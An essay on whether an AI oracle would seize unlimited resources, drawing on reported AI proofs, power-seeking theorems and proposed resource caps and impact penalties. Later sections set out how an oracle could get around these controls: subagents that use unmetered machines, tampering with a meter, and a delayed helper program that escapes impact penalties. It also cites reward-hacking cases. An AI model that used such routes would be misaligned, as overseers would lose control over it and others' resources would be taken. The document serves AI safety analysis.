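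There is no figure for how much computing the November proof used. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge works for a company with enormous computing resources and had not disclosed how much of them he used. The timeline in his letter announcing the proof, which Mowshowitz summarises, begins with a related result from OpenAI on 6 October and ends on 16 November. The collaboration itself was longer. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

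Claude would not have predicted this success. In a forecast that Mowshowitz reproduces, it put the chance that such an effort would work within 40 days at 0.05%, and dismissed any estimate above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. An attempt that costs $10 million and has a 0.05% chance of success is worth making only if the proof is worth more than $20 billion. An oracle that used this estimate and applied the stopping formula correctly would not have started. Sumner met the same pessimism in August, when many of his messages were variations on "keep going" or "believe in yourself". An oracle with a cost term can therefore stop too soon if it underestimates what further thinking would achieve.

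### Who set the budgets

Someone has now asked a machine for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and received it, without the machine consuming the solar system. This is a counterexample to Grognor's claim that any question would set off endless resource use, if the claim covers systems like Claude. It also shows that proving the hypothesis did not take astronomical amounts of computing.

The Riemann scenario never depended on the problem being that hard, though. Yudkowsky and Bostrom described a machine that was free to take any hardware, so testing their claim would require a system that chooses how much computing power to use.

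People made the important decisions in these runs. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and launched the agents. They told some groups of agents to try to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to try to disprove it. After the Euler result, they judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem and moved agents to it from the other prize problems. They replaced the model with a newer version partway through and used another AI system to pass the best ideas from group to group. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

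Claude had a little more freedom in August. Sumner left the mathematical choices to it, and it decided how to divide the work among its subagents. But an Anthropic employee had started the session, and he asked for more when Claude gave up. In November Alpöge steered the search towards a promising comparison with a simpler problem, although he wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end. No system in these accounts chose how much hardware it would have, so we can't learn from them what a system free to choose would do.

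The checking of the proof is more revealing because it shows where people chose to stop when they could have kept looking for errors. The Lean and Mathlib communities, the mathematicians and programmers who maintain Lean and its main library, list their checks in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis and that the code ran without errors. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's files with that statement. Several programs, written by different people in different programming languages, then checked the proof. About a day after the announcement, the communities declared "full confidence" in the proof.

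Someone could still find reasons to doubt the proof. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, observed that it could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. Two of these programs come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false result, but that proof relies on set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, which could in principle contain an undiscovered contradiction, as could the Peano axioms. The mathematicians did not begin the endless search for a contradiction that James_Miller describes, because they had enough evidence for their purposes and wanted to move on to understanding the ideas in the proof.

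The proof also gives an idea of how much hardware can help. Suppose a machine knew that a proof of 76,000 lines existed and looked for it by trying every possible text of that length. With 40 characters to a line and only two choices for each character, it would face more than 10^900,000 possibilities. A solar system full of computronium would make no noticeable difference to such a search. Alpöge and Claude found the proof by combining ideas from many parts of number theory, which cut the search down to something existing computers could manage. This counts against the assumption that seizing matter is the obvious way to solve a hard problem, though a maximiser would still have a reason to want more hardware.

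### A warning sign or good news

Yudkowsky, who had told the story of the solar system in 2001, took the real proof as a warning. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and said people had described it that way for decades. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, which he thinks includes making better AI. He was not suggesting that Claude had nearly seized the planet to find the proof. He compared the news to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment. That is well below weapons grade, but the company might be able to enrich it further.

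Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, drew a similar conclusion and feared that superintelligent AI might be only months away. One reply is that the problem may have been easier than everyone thought. Häggström quotes Nate Soares, who also writes on the dangers of AI, as accepting this point but adding that radically more efficient AI algorithms might then also be easier to find than expected.

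Williams was less sure that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis would extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, and thought we could end up with AI that solves the hardest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. This conflicts with Yudkowsky's view less than it seems to, because researchers can often measure whether a change to an AI system has made it faster or more accurate, whereas there is no program for checking wedding plans. An AI that struggles to plan a wedding could therefore still be very good at improving AI. Williams accepted that this was possible, since making models more capable resembles the mathematics that Claude has mastered, but thought nobody could know yet.

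The fact that nothing terrible happened is only weak evidence against the fear that a future AI will seize resources. Mowshowitz headed one section of his post "Being Alive Should Not Much Reassure You", and a short calculation supports him. People who hold that fear did not generally expect this AI to seize resources while people directed it and provided its computers. Suppose their view gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving the proof, and the opposite view gave it 100%. Someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely should now give the fearful one a probability of 49.7%. Survival would be much stronger evidence if the system had been able to take over other people's computers without anyone stopping it.

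Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, found more comfort in how Claude behaved. According to Snider, Claude had become a superhuman mathematician that people could leave unsupervised on a computer for weeks. It could have hacked into Harvard's mathematics department to look for someone else's proof, but no such story appeared in the news. Snider agreed that progress would now be very fast, but thought it lucky that AI had become superhuman at research before it could act independently in the wider world. Snider hoped that systems like Claude could take on alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

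A commenter called Random Developer replied that this would help only if there is a solution for them to find. In the commenter's view, the only kind of alignment that exists is weak, and it will fail the first time a superintelligence has a strong motive to get around it. Snider has a point about resources that the calculation leaves out. Claude worked for months on one of the hardest questions in mathematics. If it cared only about the answer, it had every reason to want more computing power, yet there is no public report that it tried to get any. That is weak evidence against the idea that a hard question is enough to make a system seek more hardware. It is weak because Alpöge has not published a record of what Claude did, and because a system trained to be helpful may have quite different goals from an oracle built only to be right.

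## Why some expect an oracle to seek unlimited resources

The fear of unlimited resource use concerns an oracle with no goal except being right. The argument has four steps:

1. The designers score the oracle only on whether its answers are right.
2. The oracle can never be completely certain that an answer is right.
3. More computing power or more evidence would make it at least slightly more likely to be right.
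4. Nothing in the score counts against getting more of them.

A maximiser with such a score would keep acquiring computers and evidence for as long as it could. This is instrumental resource acquisition, gathering resources because they help with some other goal. The argument also relies on two conditions, often left unstated. The oracle must be able to do more than print answers, for example because it has a network connection. And trying to get the resources must not reduce its chance of being right by more than the resources would increase it.

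In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that an oracle would need a goal, in reply to people who thought it wouldn't because it would "just answer questions". When you tell someone the time, you turn your head to look at a watch you bought for that purpose, even though you don't feel that you are pursuing a goal. He argued that an oracle would likewise need one to decide how to think, because very few of the things it could print are good answers and something has to steer it towards them. He concluded that the goal of answering would lead to subgoals, such as finding efficient ways to solve problems, improving its own code and acquiring information.

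LessWrong's entry on oracles adds seizing hardware to that list, on the grounds that more computing power also helps a system reach correct beliefs. This argument assumes an oracle that considers actions in the outside world as ways of improving its answers. A route-finding program also has to pick one good route out of quadrillions, but it only compares routes and cannot choose to buy a bigger computer.

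In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a more general case about systems that do consider such actions. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play chess if somebody turns it off, so it tries to prevent that. It also breaks into other machines and steals resources, because space, time, energy and matter are useful for almost any goal. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot also needs money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to rob banks. Computers are even more directly useful to an oracle than books are to the chess robot, because an oracle works out its answers by computing.

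The psychologist Steven Pinker thought that such stories project an "alpha-male psychology" onto machines. Grace (2014) quotes him in *Superintelligence 12* pointing out that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Omohundro could agree, since his robot robs the bank only for the sake of chess, not to dominate anyone. But he qualifies his argument with "unless explicitly counteracted", and it would fail at its fourth step if designers made the robot's score count stolen money against it.

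### The agent that keeps checking

An oracle might keep using resources after finding a definite answer, because it could never be certain that the answer was right. Bostrom illustrates this problem in *Superintelligence* with an agent told to make exactly one million paperclips. As *Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals, and the over-verification problem* recounts, the agent can never rule out that it has false memories or only hallucinated the paperclips. It therefore always gains slightly more by counting them again, or building more equipment to count with, than by stopping. Even a modest request could lead to infrastructure profusion in this way, as in the Riemann scenario. An oracle that has added 1 and 1 could likewise doubt its memory or its circuits.

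The doubt is worth very little, though. Suppose an oracle's answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and more hardware would reduce this to one in a billion. If a correct answer is worth V and a wrong one nothing, the improvement is worth

V × (10^−6 − 10^−9) ≈ 10^−6 × V,

or about a millionth of the answer's value. If the answer about the bridge is worth $100 million, that comes to about $100.

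An oracle with no cost term would prefer any plan that achieves this improvement to stopping, even one that uses up the planet. An oracle that counts what it spends would never spend more than about $100 on further checking, because even removing all doubt would be worth only $100. That buys 2,000 processor-hours at five cents each. Building a billion-dollar data centre for the purpose would make sense only if the answer were worth $10^15, roughly eight times the world's annual output.

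The improvement may not need new hardware either. If a check misses one error in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent of those in the original calculation, running it once reduces the chance of error from one in a million to about one in a billion. Ten such checks, each independent of the others, would reduce it to 10^−36. Most of the remaining doubt would soon come from errors that all the checks share, such as a flaw in their logic, which repeating them on a larger computer would not reveal. The third step of the argument therefore becomes weaker as the oracle becomes more certain. It doesn't fail completely, because the oracle could look for new kinds of evidence, and a maximiser with no penalty for using resources would pursue even the slightest expected gain.

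Trying to seize resources can also go wrong. People might notice the attempt and switch the oracle off before it answers, leaving it with a score of zero. If its chance of error is already one in a million, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below about one in a million. *Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals, and the over-verification problem* makes a similar point about an agent that must produce ten million paperclips every year. Taking over the Earth to recount this year's paperclips could provoke human resistance that might stop next year's production. After thousands of recounts, that is surely more likely than a mistake in the count.

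An oracle that is nearly certain of its answer therefore has a lot to lose and hardly anything to gain from seizing more resources, as long as people can still stop it. Bostrom's agent has a decisive strategic advantage, so it runs no such risk. Hard questions are more dangerous than residual doubt about easy ones like 1+1, and may deserve more of our concern. If an oracle has only a 50% chance of being right, and stolen hardware would raise this to 99%, the theft is worth trying even with a 49% chance of getting caught.

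### What the theorem about power proves

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally. The best-known mathematical support for their arguments is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), which appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2021. The paper studies Markov decision processes, which are simple models of an agent making choices. Each model specifies the states the agent can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy collects the most reward. A discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count compared with present ones.

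Turner and colleagues defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in the state now, and V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from there, with later rewards discounted. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the present reward, which the agent cannot change, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

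Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently switched off can only stay where it is, so its power is 1/2, the average value of such a number. An agent that can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average. With nine states to choose from, its power would be 9/10.

The theorems compare choices by counting the reward functions that make each one best. Imagine an agent that can end up in one of three states, which are off, on in room A, and on in room B, and is rewarded only for its final state. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to these states. Being off is best in two of them, and staying on is best in the other four. Whenever being off is best, swapping the rewards for "off" and "room A" gives a different reward function that makes staying on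 best, so being off can't be best more often than staying on. Turner and colleagues proved general versions of this result. They applied one to the video game Pac-Man, where a player who moves towards a ghost dies and can do nothing more. Most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states make it optimal to stay alive, even though few of them resemble the usual scoring.

The proofs assume a finite number of states, an agent that always knows which state it is in and follows an optimal policy, and enough symmetry to match one set of options with part of another. "Most" means most ways of redistributing the rewards, with each counted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers don't choose rewards at random, and they found an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjectured, but did not prove, that agents that care enough about the distant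 future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They said they did not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else.

The theorem also fits the oracle argument poorly because an agent with an optimal policy already has the best rule for choosing its actions. The model leaves out the work of finding that rule, so extra computers could give the agent more options but could not help it think. The fear about oracles depends on extra computing power making the answer more likely to be right, which the model does not include.

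Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extended the results to many agents that do not choose optimally, including any whose decisions depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes. Turner later warned against reading too much into such results, arguing in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* that the set of possible plans does not by itself make an AI dangerous, because the outcome also depends on how the AI chooses among them. The world determines the "alignment tax", the success an AI gives up by restricting itself to safe plans, but whether the AI accepts that loss depends on how it makes decisions. For the bridge oracle, the tax is the difference between a 99% and a 99.99% chance of being right, and an oracle that looks only at the chance of success won't accept even that loss.

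One commenter defended counting as a first guess, using an example from physics. Closing a sliding door between two containers of gas will not trap nearly all the particles on one side, because very few arrangements of the particles look like that. In principle, a device could trap them by tracking the particles and opening and closing the door at the right moments, but without one, counting predicts the result well. The commenter was not sure that AI works the same way. Training is meant to be such a device, since it selects for behaviour that would be very rare among random programs, so counting is a poor guide wherever training works as intended.

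### Useful resources that are not worth taking

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. For example, being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with randomly chosen desires, and asks whether she is more likely to choose some actions than others. He finds that she favours actions that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires and give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, improving herself or surviving, and concludes that his results "at best weakly support" Bostrom's fears.

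However, an oracle's designers choose its goal rather than picking one at random, and computing power is an obvious means of achieving it, so we can't use Gallow's calculation to predict what the oracle would do. His distinction between having and pursuing is more relevant. In one of his examples, Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and stopping to develop advanced technology would only delay the milk. An oracle scored on speed would have the same reason not to build data centres. *Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals, and the over-verification problem* replies that Sia might deliver the milk first and then convert the Earth into computronium to confirm the delivery.

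In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad builds on the same distinction and asks how far an AI would go to gain power. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe would have to show that it would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity, and he thinks the leading arguments fail to do this.

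He criticises the theorem with an example he calls Dreamland, in which engineers replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states. The agent can never leave this network and does nothing there but count sheep. In the example with rooms A and B, replacing "off" with four such states makes four of the six possible final states harmless. A harmless state then has the highest reward in two-thirds of the arrangements, so by the same method of counting, most agents would choose to count sheep. If that is right, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. If instead a clever agent would see that counting sheep is much the same as being off, we can infer little about what it would do from the number of states, and the original result also loses much of its force.

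Thorstad also doubts that swapped rewards describe agents anyone might really build. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers gives a possible set of values, but not necessarily one he could easily have grown up with. Similarly, an AI whose developers have trained it reasonably well couldn't easily end up with just any set of values that one can write down.

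These objections work well against the claim that an AI with an unknown goal will probably seek power. The four-step argument avoids them by assuming a particular goal, so a critic has to deny that a capable AI would have such a narrow one. Thorstad denies this too. He takes up Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to test treatments. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused, explaining that it would aim to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

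A chatbot's answer about an imaginary situation is weak evidence of what a more powerful system would do in a real one. But it suggests that a model trained on human writing doesn't treat a request as its only goal. If the model's other concerns also guide its actions, they would weigh against taking over someone else's data centre, even though nobody wrote a specific penalty for doing so.

### Whether anyone would build such an oracle

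Humbug, in the LessWrong thread about asking an oracle for 1+1, wondered why anyone would build one that behaved like this "in the first place". A reader of Grace's post argued that no one would pay the electricity bill for a maximiser that never stopped optimising. This is a good reason to expect that companies won't deliberately sell an oracle that never answers, but it's less reassuring about one that answers on time during testing because it can't yet access other computers. The lack of a penalty for using resources would make no visible difference until the oracle gained that access.

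Designers can also reward an AI for something other than what they want. Thorstad describes a gardening AI that was rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes. It put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any, and stopped watering. Yudkowsky, in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, makes the same point about oracles through an imaginary conversation between Alice and Bob. Alice wants an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that its safety will be limited by her ability to give it exactly that goal, and that "not doing anything except answering questions" is hard to define precisely.

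So someone might mistakenly build an oracle that seeks unlimited resources, even though nobody wants one. Still, the mistake with the tomatoes was easy to see and did no harm. A missing cost term would be catastrophic only if nobody noticed it through years of smaller failures, such as oracles overspending their cloud budgets, until a system was powerful enough to do great damage.

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the Future of Humanity Institute, offered another reason for doubt in his report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to develop as a large collection of services that do things like translate documents, design products or write software. Each service would do a limited task with limited time and resources. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, and none of them would need a lasting goal. On this view, an oracle is a service that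 receives a question and a budget and returns an answer. Drexler did not dismiss the dangers of agents, and in a later post that *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes, he wrote that he assumed their importance.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had made a related proposal in 2012 for a "tool" AI that would work like Google Maps, scoring the possible answers and displaying the results without any wishes of its own. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such tools would lose to agents, partly because agents give better answers. A system that chooses which calculations to run, which data to collect and which experiments to try will learn more than one that only works through whatever people give it. Companies that want the best answers will therefore have a reason to let their systems make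 these choices.

Gwern's argument fits well with research on metareasoning, in which a rational question-answerer picks the most valuable computation. But choosing computations includes choosing when to stop, and a system can do both on a fixed set of machines. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem tried many ideas, while OpenAI's staff decided how many agents to run. Gwern gives a good reason to expect oracles that direct their own thinking, but these oracles would need further permissions, or a way around the restrictions, before they could decide how much hardware to use.

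People might grant those permissions on the oracle's advice. According to *Tools want to become agents*, if you ask a clever tool for the best way to achieve a goal, the answer will often be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. Similarly, an oracle asked how to settle a hard question might recommend running itself on ten times as many computers. That would sometimes be sensible advice, and the person asking could still look at the price and refuse.

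Companies are now willing to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that Microsoft, xAI and Google were all promoting AI agents in 2025. This refutes the prediction that developers would stick to passive tools, but not Drexler's expectation that the tasks would be limited, since customers generally ask an agent to fix a program or book a flight and expect it to finish.

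### Whether training could produce an endless goal

A language model acquires its goals through training rather than having developers write them in. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* compares the process to training an animal. A model first learns to predict human writing, and because people express goals in their writing, it also learns what pursuing a goal looks like. Later training shapes its behaviour further. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, written to accompany a 2025 scenario about rapid AI progress, treats the resulting goals as an open question. One of its hypotheses is that a model ends up with the goals in its written specification. If so, designers can include limits on resources in the specification. But if training can produce goals that nobody specified, a model might end up with an endless goal even though its designers asked for a limited one.

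Jemal Young looked for ways this could happen in *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?*, posted on LessWrong on 11 February 2026. Developers might train a capable model on tasks that have no end, or with a reward that keeps adding up, with no endpoint or time penalty. An AI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners had such a reward, and it drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A reward like this corresponds to setting the penalty per minute to zero in the stopping formula.

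Young's third possibility was that training on limited tasks might accidentally produce a model with an endless goal of its own, but he thought this very unlikely. The goal would have to last beyond each task, work better in training than simpler habits, and survive any penalty for wasted computation.

Young rejected residual doubt as a realistic cause. He observed that current models accept good-enough results and do not seem to reason about minimizing their uncertainty. He also rejected instrumental resource acquisition, arguing that a model has no reason to keep pursuing a subgoal after achieving its main goal. A commenter objected that this assumes the model can be certain it has finished, and that some goals, such as being helpful, have no natural end. Young answered that developers already train models to be helpful, and those models stop without difficulty.

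Another commenter thought it unnatural for a capable mind to have only narrow concerns. If you discovered you were living in a computer simulation, you would care whether anyone outside was about to switch it off, even though nothing in your life or in evolution had prepared you for that question. An oracle trained on a single server might likewise start to care about the world's other computers when it learned about them. But people bring many lasting concerns to a new situation, and it is unclear whether a system trained only to answer questions would have any.

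The commenter who raised the point about being helpful also doubted that current models stop because they are satisfied. The commenter thought they stop mainly because their work gets worse as a task grows longer, and that a model with the same values and greater abilities would behave like a maximiser. This should become testable as developers remove that limitation. If the commenter is right, models will spend more and more effort rechecking answers that are already almost certainly correct, whereas Young would expect them to finish and stop.

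## Putting a cost on the resources an oracle uses

The argument for unlimited acquisition assumes that the oracle's score doesn't penalize resource use, so designers could try adding a penalty or a limit. In Stuart_Armstrong's thread about safe questions, one commenter suggested starting a question with "Consuming no more than 100 kWh of energy (gross, total)". A hundred kilowatt-hours (kWh) would run a 1,000-watt computer for 100 hours, or about four days. That is plenty for computing 1+1, and it might well cover the bridge oracle's day of simulations. The commenter couldn't think of any really dangerous way around the limit but expected to have missed some.

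### What counts as consumption

Someone objected that energy never disappears and tends to spread out in every direction, so any measure of what the oracle has "consumed" depends on where one draws the boundary. An electricity meter on the oracle's power cable would miss the energy used by the factory that made the chips and by the servers of any website the oracle consults. The objector thought that drawing the boundary correctly might be as hard as making an AI friendly in general.

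The proposer asked whether the unclear wording would let the oracle do anything, or whether the oracle would say it didn't understand the limit and do nothing. The proposer also suggested that entropy, which roughly measures how far energy has spread out, might work better. The objector knew of no simple rule that would work, because each one either left trivial loopholes or made the AI responsible for a huge share of all the energy its actions would ever affect, an amount with no meaningful relation to the harm it could do.

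A very broad limit would go wrong in the bridge example. Suppose the oracle finds that the bridge would fail in a flood, and the engineers would replace it if they knew. Making one tonne of steel takes several thousand kWh, so if the limit covered all the energy people use because of the oracle's answer, the oracle could not tell them the bridge was unsafe. It would have a reason to give whichever answer leads people to use less energy, even if that answer is false.

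Another objection was that an oracle could spend its 100 kWh on creating a new entity that would do the work and bring back the answer. The proposer replied that the word "total" was there to prevent this. A further reply was that any action, however small, eventually influences the world by more than 100 kWh, and that there is no clear boundary between such influence and deliberate manipulation.

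One commenter thought people were making this too hard, since many questions need only computing power and perhaps access to online material that hardly changes. Limiting an oracle to those resources did not seem difficult to the commenter. Such a limit avoids much of the trouble with boundaries, because a computer can count its own calculations exactly.

### Caps, cost terms and side-effect penalties

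The proposal's wording is an instruction, so it restrains an oracle only if the oracle's goal includes following instructions. Designers have more dependable ways to limit the resources an oracle uses, and these serve different purposes.

An external cap, such as a meter that cuts the power after 100 kWh, limits an oracle whatever its goals are, so James_Miller's search for a contradiction in arithmetic would end within days. However, as with a fixed time limit, an oracle that is not otherwise penalized for using resources might use the full 100 kWh on every question. A cap also doesn't limit computing on machines it doesn't cover.

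A cost term is part of the oracle's own objective. The oracle maximises V·q − c·r, where V is again the value of a perfect answer, q is the quality of the answer it gives, r is the amount of resources the meter records, and c is the cost per unit. This is the same trade-off that produced the stopping time earlier, and it gives the oracle a reason to use less than it could. But the oracle has no reason to save resources the meter does not record, and it would have a reason to tamper with the meter if it could.

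A side-effect penalty is also part of the objective, but it lowers the oracle's score for changes to the rest of the world. It could penalise the oracle for stealing a data centre, even if no meter tracked its use. It would do little to stop the oracle from running its own computer all year on a single question, because that hardly affects anything else.

### A meter on the wrong machine

Suppose a cost term counts only the computing done on the oracle's own machine. The oracle can use 100 units of computing to answer a question alone, with a 95% chance of being right. Or it can use one unit to recruit a subagent, another program that works toward the oracle's goal. The subagent uses 5,000 units on other people's machines and raises the chance to 99%. A correct answer adds 100 to the oracle's score, and each counted unit subtracts 0.1.

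| | Chance of being right | Metered units | Units used elsewhere | Score with this meter | Score if the meter covered everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 95% | 100 | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| Recruit a subagent | 99% | 1 | 5,000 | 98.9 | −401.1 |

The oracle recruits the subagent, even though total resource use is then fifty times greater. Raising the penalty on resource use, c, doesn't help, because the subagent's lead is 4 + 99c. If the designers raise c from 0.1 to 0.5, the lead grows from 13.9 to 53.5.

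The cost term can even create the problem. If the subagent had only a 90% chance of being right, an oracle with no cost term would answer alone, because its own chance is 95%. With the cost term, using the subagent scores 89.9 and answering alone scores 85, so the oracle recruits the subagent. If the meter counted all resources, the oracle would reject even the 99% subagent once that subagent used more than 139 units elsewhere.

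Tim Tyler described the general problem in 2009 in *Stopping Superintelligence*, where he asked how to build a machine that doesn't mind being switched off. He pointed out that a machine may multiply its powers by building other machines or hiring contractors. People could then switch it off and still face "an army of its minions" carrying on with its task. In a later forum discussion, he added that even a machine with a modest goal can often reach it simply and effectively by building a helper to gather as many resources as possible, and that the helper may continue unsupervised after its maker is satisfied. An oracle could therefore answer a question and stop while a helper it built keeps running.

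Tyler proposed that the machine count its minions as part of itself and switch them off too, and that it keep track of its contractors and tell them to stop. He thought this would make many such dangers fairly easy to avoid if people made safety a priority. Although it is much harder to count helpers that nobody recognises as such, developers can already do some of this accounting. Willison describes a coding assistant that sent a subagent to search his website's code and waited for its report. OpenAI's token count for the Navier–Stokes problem covered the whole group of agents that found the proof.

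### Comparing the world with and without the AI

One could measure what has changed in the world instead of looking for helpers. Stuart Armstrong, who had started the thread, proposed this in *The mathematics of reduced impact* in 2012. If an AI has little impact, he reasoned, the world should look much the same without it. The AI would forecast the future twice, once assuming that it runs and once assuming that a random fault stops it from running, and its score would fall as the difference between the forecasts grew. He suggested comparing the forecasts on a huge number of measurements, such as every country's GDP, the volume of sewage pumped through each city and ticket prices for travelling circuses.

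Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the objective as

U = u − μR,

where u is the utility from the task, R is the impact, and μ (mu) sets how heavily impact counts. They gave u an upper limit but R none, so that success at the task could never make up for an enormous impact.

Their method can't measure the AI's own electricity use, because that differs between the two worlds as soon as the AI does anything. It can measure the whole county's use if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. An oracle that thought for a day on its own computer would then receive almost no penalty, while one that seized data centres would noticeably change the county's figures. This penalty could prevent the takeover, but the oracle would still need a cost term to make it stop thinking.

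The objection that every action has distant effects applies here too. A commenter on the 2012 post imagined asking an oracle whether a program halts. Reading the answer makes you sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. To keep the world as it would have been, the oracle breaks out and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can.

Another commenter replied that the penalty depends on what the AI expects. The oracle would not normally know which sneeze will stop which hurricane, so its forecast for Florida is about the same either way, and it has nothing to correct. This also answers part of the objection to the 100 kWh limit, since most of an action's remote effects on energy use are unpredictable and average out. But the steel for a new bridge is quite predictable, so designers would have to exempt the effects of an honest answer, as Bostrom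 proposed. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss similar loopholes for the effects people want.

### Keeping other goals within reach

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) did not use the long list of measurements. Their penalty is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state of its world. If breaking a vase puts 10 of a room's 100 possible states permanently out of reach, the penalty is 0.1. They preferred a penalty to a ban on irreversible actions because a ban would prevent a robot from making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

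A loss has to be measured against something, and researchers tried several comparisons in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. When they compared the world with its starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a diner couldn't eat it. When they compared it with a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent rescued a vase from the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, with an allowance for delayed effects, avoided both mistakes.

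Their main version does little to restrain an oracle that wants hardware, because it penalises only lost options, and taking over a data centre gives the oracle more. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalised gains as well. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of extra goals that the agent does not pursue and measures how much each action would change its ability to achieve them:

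penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

new reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s).

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could collect for extra goal i if it took action a in state s. ∅ stands for doing nothing, and Σ adds up the changes for all the extra goals. R is the ordinary reward for the task. The scale is usually the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over the extra goals, and λ (lambda) is the weight of the penalty.

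Suppose the bridge oracle has two extra goals, and if it does nothing, it can collect 4 for one and 6 for the other. A day of simulations ties up its computer and lowers these to 3.9 and 5.9. Taking over the data centres raises them to 9 and 16. With λ = 0.67, the simulations score 0.99 − 0.67 × 0.2/10, or about 0.977. The takeover scores 0.9999 − 0.67 × 15/10, which is slightly below zero, so the oracle runs the simulations.

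Turner and colleagues tested five gridworlds in which an agent could do damage on the way to its goal, for example by pushing a crate into a corner or disabling its own off-switch. An ordinary agent failed three of them, one using relative reachability failed two, and one using attainable utility preservation passed all five, even though its extra goals were random. In one of the worlds, five extra goals were enough. The successful agent had a perfect model of its world, but a version that learned by trial and error still disabled the off-switch. Turner and colleagues also expected relative reachability to pass every test if it used the same comparison as attainable utility preservation and penalised gains.

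The weight λ also mattered. When it was above 1, the agent never reached its goal, because doing so would have ended the episode and its chance to achieve anything else.

### How a subagent gets past the penalty

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong described a serious gap in this method. In his example, a robot wants to press a blue button, and the penalty depends on how quickly it could reach a red one. The robot builds a second robot and programs it to do nothing for two turns, then do whatever the first robot wants. While building it, the first robot could still reach the red button just as quickly, so it incurs no penalty. The first robot then does nothing from that point on. Because the penalty compares each of its actions with doing nothing, the penalty stays at zero whatever the second robot does.

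An oracle could do the same by starting a program with a short delay and then sitting idle while the program took over the data centres. The cost term in the earlier example counted only the oracle's own computing, and this penalty measures only the oracle's own abilities, so neither covers what a helper program does.

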